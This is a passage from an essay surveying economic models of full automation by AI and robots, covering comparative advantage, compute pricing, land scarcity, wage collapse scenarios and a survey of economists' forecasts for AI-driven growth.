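Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero because companies keep inventing new products, whereas the formula treats machine-made goods as a single product that people get tired of. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still receive almost none of Mongolia's income, largely because people can now buy cars and smartphones.

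Coca-Cola shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Only Coca-Cola can make the original Coke, and it can limit supply to keep the price up, which human workers as a group can't do. Yet its share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as competitors invented new drinks. Being human might give workers the same kind of advantage as Coke's recipe, which people value but can live without.

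Other things will also be scarce, including land, beaches and historical artifacts. Mining alone is 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6%. People's time is limited too, and an hour at a human concert is an hour away from machine-made entertainment. If the machine-made entertainment is good enough, people may decline the concert even when it is free. Trammell compares this with riding a slow, bumpy horse, which few commuters would do at any price.

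Imas and Trammell both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. Machines also became cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both should have raised the labor share, but it fell because new technology created more uses for capital.

Imas replies that artisans lost out to factories when most people could afford only the cheapest shirt or chair. Once everybody can afford factory goods, demand may return to handmade ones, as the spending of billionaires suggests. Imas also claims less than the formula might suggest, namely that labor's share of income may well fall but the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

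Trammell answered in the comments that the rich have probably spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. If greater wealth alone shifted spending toward performers, they would now earn a large part of national income. Using billionaires' spending to predict future spending is like using a medieval English lord's spending to predict how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today, because the lord had no cars, films or computers to buy.

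This seems a convincing answer to the billionaire argument. The history of the last two centuries also supports Trammell's view. Cunningham points out that people once got their clothes, furniture and music from a local tailor, joiner and fiddler, and now mostly get them from factories and recordings. Baumol's horn players still need two and a half hours of work for each performance, but listeners got around this weak link with recordings, which let millions of people hear a performance without hiring the players again.

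If the American economy grew a hundredfold, even a 5% labor share would be over nine times what all American workers combined earn today, which would leave room for good jobs. But Trammell notes that a few famous entertainers could receive most of that income, because one footballer can perform for a billion viewers while a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Ordinary workers would need millions of customers who still wanted a person for everyday services, and many taxi passengers already prefer a car without a driver.

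## Comparative advantage and the price of human work

In the last chapter's examples, nurses and musicians keep their jobs because machines can't do the work or because customers want a person. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the worst producer can gain by specializing, requires neither condition, so economists often cite it when someone argues that machines will be better than people at every task. The principle is correct, and it is a reason to expect some work for people after full automation. The pay for that work would depend mainly on whether people and machines compete for something that nobody can make more of.

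### England, Portugal and a fast typist

David Ricardo explained the principle in 1817 with an example about trade. England needs 100 workers to make a certain amount of cloth in a year and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal is better at both, and needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes its own cloth and wine, England needs 220 workers and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth for both countries and Portugal all the wine, England needs only 200 and Portugal 160.

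Both countries gain from trade because England gives up less wine than Portugal does to make a unit of cloth. The 100 English workers who make that cloth could instead make 0.83 units of wine, while the 90 Portuguese workers needed to make the same amount of cloth could make 1.125.

Comparative advantage determines which goods each country makes, but it sets no minimum on what workers earn. If a unit of cloth trades for a unit of wine, 100 English workers earn as much as 80 Portuguese workers, so English pay is 80% of Portuguese pay. Suppose instead that England needed 10,000 workers for the cloth and 12,000 for the wine. It would still give up only 0.83 units of wine for each unit of cloth, so it would still specialize in cloth. But at the same price, each English worker would earn a hundredth as much as before.

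The popular version of the argument comes from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith imagines Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith argues that AI will be in Marc's position. It may be better than people at everything, but compute, the computing capacity it uses to do work, will always be limited.

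In Smith's example, an AI could use some compute to provide an hour-long medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor treats the patients, even though the AI is five times better at treating them.

The doctor's pay depends on the price of compute. Since the AI's appointment is worth five times as much, a patient will pay a human no more than a fifth of what the AI costs. If the compute costs $2,000, the limit is $400, and the doctor can charge the full $200. If the price falls to $500, the doctor can charge at most $100. Smith replies that compute can't become this cheap, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of AI rises "without limit".

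### People measured in compute

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what happens to the price of compute when machines can do everything. In Restrepo's model, people or compute can do any kind of work, which the formula labels ω:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω).

Here X is the amount of work done, L is human labor, Q is compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. AGI arrives when α is finite for every kind of work. People then know how to do everything with compute, but they may not have enough compute to do it all. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines use.

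Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. An AI therapist might lack warmth, for example, but it would be available at any hour and never get tired. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for athletes, since spectators want to watch people struggle. They add that growth doesn't require AGI in this full sense, as long as compute can do some set of tasks that are enough on their own to keep output growing.

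Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless that work either expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and its price stays limited. Bottleneck work includes more than the weak links of the previous chapter. In the production function from the first chapter, every input is a bottleneck unless the elasticity of substitution is infinite, because an input in fixed supply keeps becoming more valuable as the others grow.

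In a small example of the model, 100 people can each do a day of medicine or a day of engineering, and output is the square root of the product of the days spent on each. Replacing a doctor for a day takes 8 units of compute, and replacing an engineer takes 2. Without compute, 50 people do each job, output is 50, and everybody earns 0.50.

| Units of compute | What people do | What compute does | Output | Price of compute | Wage | Labor share |
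|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both jobs | Nothing | 50 | – | 0.50 | 100% |
| 200 | Medicine | Engineering | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 800 | Medicine | Engineering | 200 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8,000 | Medicine | Both jobs | 1,100 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 80,000 | Medicine | Both jobs | 10,100 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 1% |

Between 200 and 800 units, people and compute specialize completely, as England and Portugal do. Wages double over this range because engineering becomes plentiful while doctors stay scarce. Once compute grows enough that another day of medicine is worth more than the engineering 8 units of compute could do, compute moves into medicine too. Restrepo proves that compute eventually moves into all bottleneck work, because an economy can't keep growing efficiently if one necessary kind of work expands while another stays fixed.

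Ricardo's principle allows AGI to do the same work as humans, though many people think otherwise, because it requires only one of the two countries to specialize. If Portugal were so large that England couldn't make enough cloth for it, Portugal would make both goods, and cloth would trade at the Portuguese cost of 1.125 units of wine. An English cloth worker would then earn 90% of a Portuguese wage, because 90 Portuguese workers can replace 100 English ones. The AGI economy is like this very large Portugal, so the cost of doing a person's work with AGI limits that person's wage.

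Once compute does both jobs, output depends only on total resources, with people counted in units of compute:

Y = A(Q + CEU × H).

Here H is the number of people and A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is 0.125 in the example. CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace a person in the job where replacement takes the most compute. In the example that job is medicine, so CEU is 8 and the wage is A × CEU, or 1. When people have different skills, the formula adds up a separate CEU for each skill. Compute and labor previously raised each other's value, but now their contributions to output are just added together, so more compute no longer raises wages.

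This limit applies to people who do supplementary work. If musicians earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, somebody would use the compute instead. In the model, nobody automates such work because so many people already do it that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Labor's share of income goes to zero because compute keeps growing while the compute equivalent of the population doesn't. This could take some time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^15 or more. On those figures, eight billion brains could still do thousands of times as many operations as all the world's computers. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human share negligible.

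Smith is therefore only partly right about the price of compute. The price stays above zero because compute always has another use, but it doesn't rise without limit. In the model, once algorithms stop improving, more compute can only lower the price or leave it unchanged. Total spending on AI grows enormously because society buys more compute, not because each unit becomes more valuable.

The model also shows that wages change only if AI improves more at one job than at the other. If new algorithms halve the compute needed for both jobs, each unit of compute produces twice as much and the wage remains 1. But if replacing a doctor took 2 units, the same as replacing an engineer, people would have no comparative advantage and would earn 0.50, as they did without compute.

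### The no-AGI zone

In this example wages never fall below their level without compute. Restrepo proves that this holds for the workforce's total wages under any production function with constant returns to scale. Suppose a small fraction n of the workforce, with the usual mix of skills, moves to a zone without AGI and works as people did before AGI. If total wages in the old economy were W₀, constant returns imply that the zone produces n × W₀.

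The rest of the economy loses n × W, where W is total wages in the AGI economy, because each worker's wage equals what that worker adds to output. Under competition, production already yields the most output possible, so setting up the zone can't increase the total. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, so W is at least W₀. In the example, the 10 people who leave produce 5 in the zone, and the rest of the economy loses 10.

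The proof compares total wages, so workers whose skills are easy to replace may still lose. Its baseline is also an economy with no compute, while today's workers already benefit from compute and earn more because it can't yet do their jobs.

Suppose the example economy has 8,000 units of compute, but AI can only do engineering. All 100 people work as doctors and earn 3.16 each. If AI becomes able to do medicine too, output rises from 632 to 1,100, but the wage falls to 1. That is still twice the wage without compute, consistent with the proof, but about two-thirds less than the doctors earned before. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek likewise expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

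Restrepo finds that such falls occur when compute is plentiful and AI learns new tasks one at a time. If AI can already do the tasks and compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly, as in the table. Thompson and colleagues expect a mix of the two and consider the gain to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo suggests. They cite research by Autor and Thompson showing that wages have fallen when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks.

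The proof also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land or energy, people who move to the zone must take some of it out of the AGI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AGI to help increase the supply of both. The economists Benzell and Fradkin are less confident. In their podcast discussion of the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, they imagine people going into the forest to start again and finding that AI has already used the wood.

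### A copy of Marc

AI researchers often object to the comparison with Marc because software can be copied, whereas Marc needs a secretary only because there is one of him. If a copy of Marc costs $5 an hour to run and types ten times as fast as the secretary, Marc can make deals while the copy types, so the secretary's work is worth at most $0.50 an hour. The secretary still has a comparative advantage in typing, but as a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* pointed out, comparative advantage guarantees work without guaranteeing enough pay to buy food.

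This objection refutes the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a good living. It doesn't show that wages will be that low, because the price of a copy depends on what else the copy could do. In Restrepo's model, each new unit of compute adds as much output as the last. An investor who can build copies cheaply still won't rent one to Marc for less than it would earn elsewhere. Prices could also fall along with the wage.

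Copying can generally push wages below what people need to live on only if each new copy is worth less than the one before, which happens if something else runs short. Smith largely accepts this. The introduction to a 2026 repost of his essay explains that his argument depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips qualifies, but a shortage of energy or land does not, because people need both. In the original, Smith warned that without protection, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food, much as city land became too valuable for stables when cars replaced horses.

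### One hundred people and one hundred fields

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, bases the argument on a shortage of land, which people would have to share with AGI workers and other capital. For a simple example without the other capital, suppose there are 100 people and 100 fields, and daily output is the square root of the product of workers and fields. A robot can do exactly what a person can, and a person needs 0.20 units of output a day to live.

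| Robots | Output | Wage | Rent for one field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 525 | 250 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

If it costs 0.05 a day to build and run a robot, firms keep building until they have 9,900. The wage is then a quarter of what a person needs to live. In the past, hunger would have reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. Barnett points out that wages would not recover this way if robots cost less than people need to live on, because the cost of the robots then determines how far wages can fall.

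Giving people and robots different strengths would raise the wage somewhat, as it did for the doctors, but would not guarantee a wage of 0.20. Keeping the number of robots below 525 would guarantee that wage, so everybody could earn a living. This is the argument for Smith's proposal to restrict the energy and land that data centers use.

The size of the fall depends heavily on landowners' share of total income. In the example it is half, so a hundredfold increase in workers cuts wages by 90%. If it were 5%, the same increase would cut them by only 21%, and halving them would take a millionfold increase. But the share might not stay at 5%, because if land is hard to replace, the share grows as robots multiply.

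Better technology pushes wages back up. If AI made every worker and field ten times as productive, the wage with 9,900 robots would return to 0.50. In an extension of Restrepo's model, compute is also used for research. If compute grows at rate g, technology eventually grows at g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, technology and wages both grow 10% a year and output grows 30%, so labor's share of income still falls toward zero.

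Combined with Barnett's fixed land, this implies that if robots multiply as fast as compute, wages keep rising as long as 1/β is larger than the landowners' share of income. When β is 2 and the landowners' share is half, the two effects cancel and wages stay flat. If their share is 5% instead, wages grow by about 9% a year. So people who agree about full automation can still expect different wages, because they disagree about how scarce land will be and how quickly ideas will run out.

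Barnett expects ideas to run out eventually. He calculates that even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that wages can't rise forever, but it has little bearing on the next century. Yet Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. For the early decades, he argues instead that AGI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they need, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a monumental task.

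Thompson and colleagues suggest that compute may be the scarcer of the two. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018. If compute stops growing, labor's share doesn't go to zero, and Smith's argument works well because the limit applies only to AI. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slow progress in chips is therefore weak evidence that AI workers will stay scarce.

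### The cost of hiring and of leaving

People might not find work even at a low wage, because trade can use up more than it gains. Ricardo's example leaves out shipping. If the voyage from Portugal uses up more than about a quarter of the wine, trade is no longer worthwhile, and each country makes its own.

Hiring people has similar costs. An employer has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. A warehouse where robots move at dangerous speeds would have to slow them down around a human worker. If a person's work is worth 0.05 a day and these costs come to 0.06, nobody will hire that person even at a wage of zero. The costs could fall if AI supervisors make people easier to manage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they will. More generally, *On comparative advantage and AGI* finds no economic law that ensures there are as many jobs as people who want them.

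When trade stops, England can grow its own grapes because it has land. People without jobs can likewise work for one another only if they have something to work with, such as land. In the example with 9,900 robots, a worker who leaves to farm a whole field produces 1 a day but has to pay 5 in rent. Even the most profitable plot, a hundredth of a field, produces 0.10 and rents for 0.05, which leaves the same 0.05 that the worker could earn by staying.

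Equipment can create the same problem, even though people can make more of it. Benzell points out that Restrepo's model leaves out the possibility that investors build robots instead of computers for people to use. A baker who wants to leave the AGI economy needs an oven. If robots earn investors 30% a year, the baker will have to pay 30% a year to finance the oven. Benzell still thinks there is about a 70% chance that average wages will be higher a century after AGI.

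A worker who owns a field can leave and produce 1 a day, as before the robots came, but has no reason to, because the field rents for 5. Restrepo defends the optimistic conclusion by counting these rents along with wages, which together rise from 100 to 505 in the example, and argues that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole. If each of the 100 people owns one field, everybody's income rises from 1 to 5.05, but if one person owns all the fields, the other 99 have only their wage of 0.05.

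In *Life after work*, on the blog of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. In the example, raising all 100 wages from 0.05 to the 0.20 that people need would cost 15 a day, or 3% of the rent.

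## Economic models that do assume full automation

Barnett's economy of workers, robots and fields is one of the simplest models of full automation. Economists have built more detailed ones since at least 2001. Most predict much faster growth and a fall in labor's share of income toward zero. Their predictions for wages differ, and a few show how better machines could leave later generations worse off.

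### Wages that follow the price of computers

Writing in 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, changed a standard growth model as little as possible to let computers replace people. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ,

where A is general technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor L is the sum of human workers and machine workers. The price of computers halves every two years.

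At first a machine worker costs far more than a person, so nobody builds one, and ordinary computers raise wages by complementing human work. Once machine workers become cheap enough, investors build them until another one would only just pay for itself. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, halving every two years.

Growth speeds up in Hanson's model because the workforce can now expand as fast as investors buy computers. If population grows 1.5% a year and general technology improves 1% a year, the economy grows 4.3% a year before this change and 45% after it. Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

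In a more gradual version, computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them. If jobs are ranked by that advantage, and it is three times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. The wage falls by only about a quarter in those years, because people keep moving to jobs where their advantage is larger. It falls much faster once no such jobs are left.

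Wages recover if customers insist on being served by people. If that demand keeps 5% of output for human workers, their pay rises with output again, and output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Hanson supported the model's fast growth with a separate projection from historical trends, in which the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. That has not happened, but the model contains no date, so the error is stronger evidence against the projection than against the model's account of wages.

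### How better machines can impoverish later generations

In Hanson's model, investors can always fund more machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, examine what happens if that money has to come from wages. People in their model live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and save half their pay, and the old live on the machines and skills they bought with those savings. Machines can do only unskilled work, so this is not quite full automation. The paper then considers an unexpected tenfold increase in the productivity of every machine.

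| | Before | When machines improve | Two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |

The old, who own the machines and the skills, enjoy a boom. The young earn half as much as before and so save half as much, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and skills. Every later generation is about a fifth worse off than people were before the improvement, even though output is a quarter higher.

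"Misery" is a strong word for this result. The figures imply that a person in the later generations consumes 1.0 when young and 20.6 when old, compared with 2.6 and 13.0 before. Lifetime consumption is higher, but in this model the gain in old age doesn't make up for the loss in youth. On paper, the government could also make every generation better off simply by taking about a fifth of the machines from the generation that enjoys the boom, keeping them, and paying the income from them to the young.

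Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues reach a similar result with software in *Robots Are Us* (2015). As Imas explains in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, their model economy produces corn from capital and code, and prayers from human labor. When code lasts longer, programmers at first earn more because their work keeps its value. But the old code then competes with new code, and programmers have to take jobs producing prayers. Wages fall, so savings and the capital stock fall too. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below its starting level, with wages down 25% and capital down 65%.

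These outcomes depend heavily on who saves and how much. If people in the same simulation save most of their income, longer-lasting code leaves later generations permanently better off. Imas notes that if people lived forever, the high return on scarce capital would lead them to save more until the shortage ended. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments a long time to respond.

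In some versions of the model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), a small improvement in robots harms later generations, while a large one helps them. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that only capitalists and skilled workers save. Automation then raises growth and inequality, and wages fall at first and can take generations to recover.

### What the survey of models finds

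Trammell and Korinek put many of these models into a common framework, which they revised in 2025. They find that in almost all of them, if machines become good enough substitutes for workers to drive growth without them, growth speeds up dramatically and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Suppose each machine can build one more machine a year, so their number doubles annually. If better technology then lets each machine build two, their number triples each year. Growth keeps accelerating for as long as the technology improves.

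Wages depend on how well machines can substitute for workers and on whether something like land is scarce. The table assumes that technology keeps making machines, but not people, more productive.

| Machines and people | Is land scarce? | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | No | Keeps accelerating | Rise ever faster |
| Perfect substitutes | No | Keeps accelerating | Stagnate |
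| Close but imperfect substitutes | Yes | Settles at a higher rate | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes | Yes | Settles at a higher rate | Fall toward zero |

Land slows growth in a fully automated economy less than one might expect, because natural resources receive under 5% of income today. If landowners receive 5% and technology improves 1% a year, the economy grows 20% a year. With the same improvement in technology, an economy that also needs a fixed number of workers, and in which capital receives a third of income, grows 1.5% a year.

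Wages can fall even without a shortage of land if investors stop buying the equipment that people use. Suppose a baker's output is the square root of the number of ovens, and the baker receives half of it. If robots that need no human help earn 5% a year, investors buy ovens until another oven also earns 5%. That happens at 100 ovens, and the baker earns 5. If better robots earn 10%, investors keep only 25 ovens, and the wage falls to 2.5. Benzell found this mechanism missing from Restrepo's model.

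Trammell and Korinek also show that full automation doesn't require robots to get cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $1 million a year and always will, while a worker earns $50,000. If wages grow 2% a year, they reach $1 million in about 150 years, and employers start buying robots. An economist who thinks full automation will never happen therefore has to argue that such machines are impossible at any price, or that wages will stop growing first.

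Automating research but not production could do much less. Using a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run growth in output per person only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. The short-run effect could be larger. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that capacity has doubled about every ten months.

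### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh give the most detailed account of the path to full automation. In their model, machines can do only tasks below a threshold of complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little computation, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, though people find it easy. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has.

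Let Φ be the share of tasks below the threshold, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Machines spread over the automated tasks, so each of these gets K/Φ machines, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. People earn more than machines as long as they are scarcer, which means that K/Φ is greater than L/(1 − Φ). Their advantage disappears when the two are equal, at

Φ = K/(K + L).

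With ten machines per worker, once machines can do more than 10/11, or 91%, of the tasks, some people have to work alongside machines on automated tasks, where one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, which makes the tasks strong complements. For one worker and ten machines, their formula gives these results.

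| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage falls by 85% while 9% of tasks still require people. Complementarity makes the wage rise higher before the fall but doesn't change where the fall ends, because the formula for Φ doesn't contain the elasticity.

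The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In a growing economy people build more of them, which makes labor scarcer again and moves the point at which wages collapse closer to 100% automation. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, wages eventually collapse no matter how much people save.

If task complexity has no limit, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the numbers Korinek and Suh choose, the stock of machines can grow 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth; at 15%, wages grow 6% a year. Above 18%, wages collapse even though human tasks never run out.

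Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

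Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. The scenarios' figures imply that pay ends up at about 36% of its starting level in both AGI scenarios. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, concludes from the differences between the scenarios that economic policy must be able to adapt as events unfold.

The 36% figure assumes that a person and a unit of capital are equally good at automated tasks, which nobody can yet check. Trammell and Korinek point out that other versions of the formula fit past data just as well and imply a much higher or lower wage after full automation. They consider the initial rise in wages robust, but not the later fall.

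Korinek and Suh's extensions make the outlook for wages worse in some cases and better in others. If 10% of income goes to the owners of a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and workers are no longer scarcer than machines after 25 years. If machines also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. If workers differ in the complexity of the tasks they can do, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else's wages only match the return on machines.

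A government could also prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted to maximize wage growth would start doing this around year 14. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces almost nothing compared with what it could have.

### Two other ways to set up the problem

The economist Jakub Growiec replaces capital and labor with hardware and software as the inputs to production. Hardware is whatever performs physical actions, including muscles, engines and robots. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thought and computer programs. Hardware and software are complements because production needs both, but people and machines can substitute for each other within each category. Trammell and Korinek describe a related work by Growiec as an account of how growth has accelerated with people's capacity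 to process energy and information.

This division can explain why machines raised wages for two centuries and might later lower them. In the formula for the baker and the ovens, with an elasticity of 0.5, the baker can be treated as supplying only instructions. Increasing the hardware from one unit to ten still raises the baker's wage from 0.50 to 1.65. Adding ten programs that can do the baker's thinking then raises output from 1.82 to 10.5 but lowers the baker's wage to 0.45. An economist who counted both the ovens and the programs as capital would see the same input first raise the wage and then lower it.

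Cunningham skips the transition and adds AGI workers to a standard model. The number of AGIs starts at 100 million, roughly the number of high-end AI chips likely to exist in 2030, and doubles every year. The model gives labor two-thirds of income, as many textbooks do. Cunningham writes that doubling the workforce would raise GDP by a third, but the formula gives 59%, since 2^(2/3) is 1.59. The workforce also wouldn't double immediately. If all the AGIs worked in the United States, alongside about 170 million people, total labor would grow 37% in the first year and 90% in the fifth.

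Capital would grow too, so Cunningham expects output to soon double every year, until energy, land or minerals run short. The calculation doesn't track wages, but the same formula implies that each doubling of the workforce lowers wages by 21% until capital catches up.

Cunningham also considers the objection that new technology spreads slowly. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After potential output doubles five times, it is 32 times its starting level, and 3.5% of that gap is more than the whole economy produced at the start. This is a good answer to the claim that slow adoption would keep growth normal after AGI arrives, but it doesn't address when AGI will arrive.

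### A small literature outside the top journals

In 2001 Hanson found very little research on the long-run economics of machine intelligence. Most of the models above have circulated as working papers, which economists can publish without a journal's approval. When Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in September 2025, they still listed Hanson's 2001 paper and Korinek and Suh's paper as working papers. Berg and colleagues published theirs in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, a leading specialist journal. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 article appeared in the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious economics journals, but it set aside the case of full automation.

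No one seems to have published a count of full-automation models. *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Surveys*, sorted more than 4,600 papers by theme and found research concentrated on topics such as supply chains and labor markets. These themes don't show how many papers considered full automation, because a paper on labor markets can assume any degree of automation. In June 2026, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* described most academic economists as "oddly uninterested" in the subject and noted that most of the economists who take AI most seriously work outside universities.

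The subject has nevertheless moved closer to the center of the discipline. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose working papers most American economists follow, has produced a volume of sixteen studies called *The economics of transformative AI*. It covers growth, jobs, the concentration of power and risks to human survival. One chapter is Restrepo's model of compute and wages, with the response by Thompson and colleagues. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by the conference's organizers, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists open questions, including some about safety, human well-being and the transition.

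Jones's essay on weak links appeared in the summer of 2026 in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which publishes essays for economists in every field. It begins with the question of what would happen if machines could perform every task a human can. Much of the answer is about why the economy would take a long time to reach that point, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Although the journal published the essay, its managing editor called the automation of all production "hard to imagine" in a post about it on the blog Conversable Economist.

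### Assumptions that full automation leaves in place

Models of full automation change the usual assumptions about what machines can do but keep most other standard economic assumptions. Nearly all of them assume competitive markets in which everyone who wants a job finds one. Trammell and Korinek consider this assumption harmless for an economy like that of the past century, but they warn that if wages fell drastically, economists might also have to model widespread unemployment.

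Most of the models also assume that people buy what the machines make and that somebody invests whatever people save. In Imas's example of what could happen otherwise, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, owners spend 20 cents, and nobody invests the rest. If labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Imas thinks this is unlikely, because it would happen only if owners ran out of things to want, firms stopped investing, and governments did nothing.

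Secure property matters most to how people fare after wages collapse. Korinek and Suh model everyone as a single household that owns all the machines and all the labor. This household gets richer when wages collapse, so the model can't show what happens to someone who owns no machines. Hanson finds that human consumption can rise rapidly while wages fall, provided people keep a constant share of the economy's capital. His model assumes that share, although by then machines do nearly all the work and greatly outnumber the people who own them.

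## What economists forecast when told to assume very capable AI

Most economists don't use models of full automation, perhaps because they doubt that machines will ever be capable enough or that the economy would respond as those models predict. Karger and colleagues tested these explanations by asking economists and others what would happen to growth and work if AI became very capable by 2030.

### Five groups and three scenarios

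Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

The economists may not be typical of the profession. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, 43 study growth and technology and 24 study AI, and only two came from the team's list of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. They were also younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

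Everyone received three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance software jobs | Robots in the home | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of those that take a person a day | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Respectable short stories |
| Moderate | Almost all that take up to five days | Load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people | Novels a publisher would accept |
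| Rapid | Better than any human freelancer | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people | Prizewinning novels |

An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than that person's salary. Economists therefore couldn't dismiss the rapid scenario by arguing that AI would be too expensive to use. But the scenarios described only what AI could do, and the instructions included a warning that regulation, social norms or the work of integrating AI into organizations could delay its adoption.

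Respondents gave the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario.

### Similar odds and modest effects

The average economist gave a 47% chance to the moderate scenario and 14% to the rapid one. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. "AI experts" covers both the company staff and the policy researchers, as it does in most of Karger and colleagues' results. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

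| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Annual growth, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
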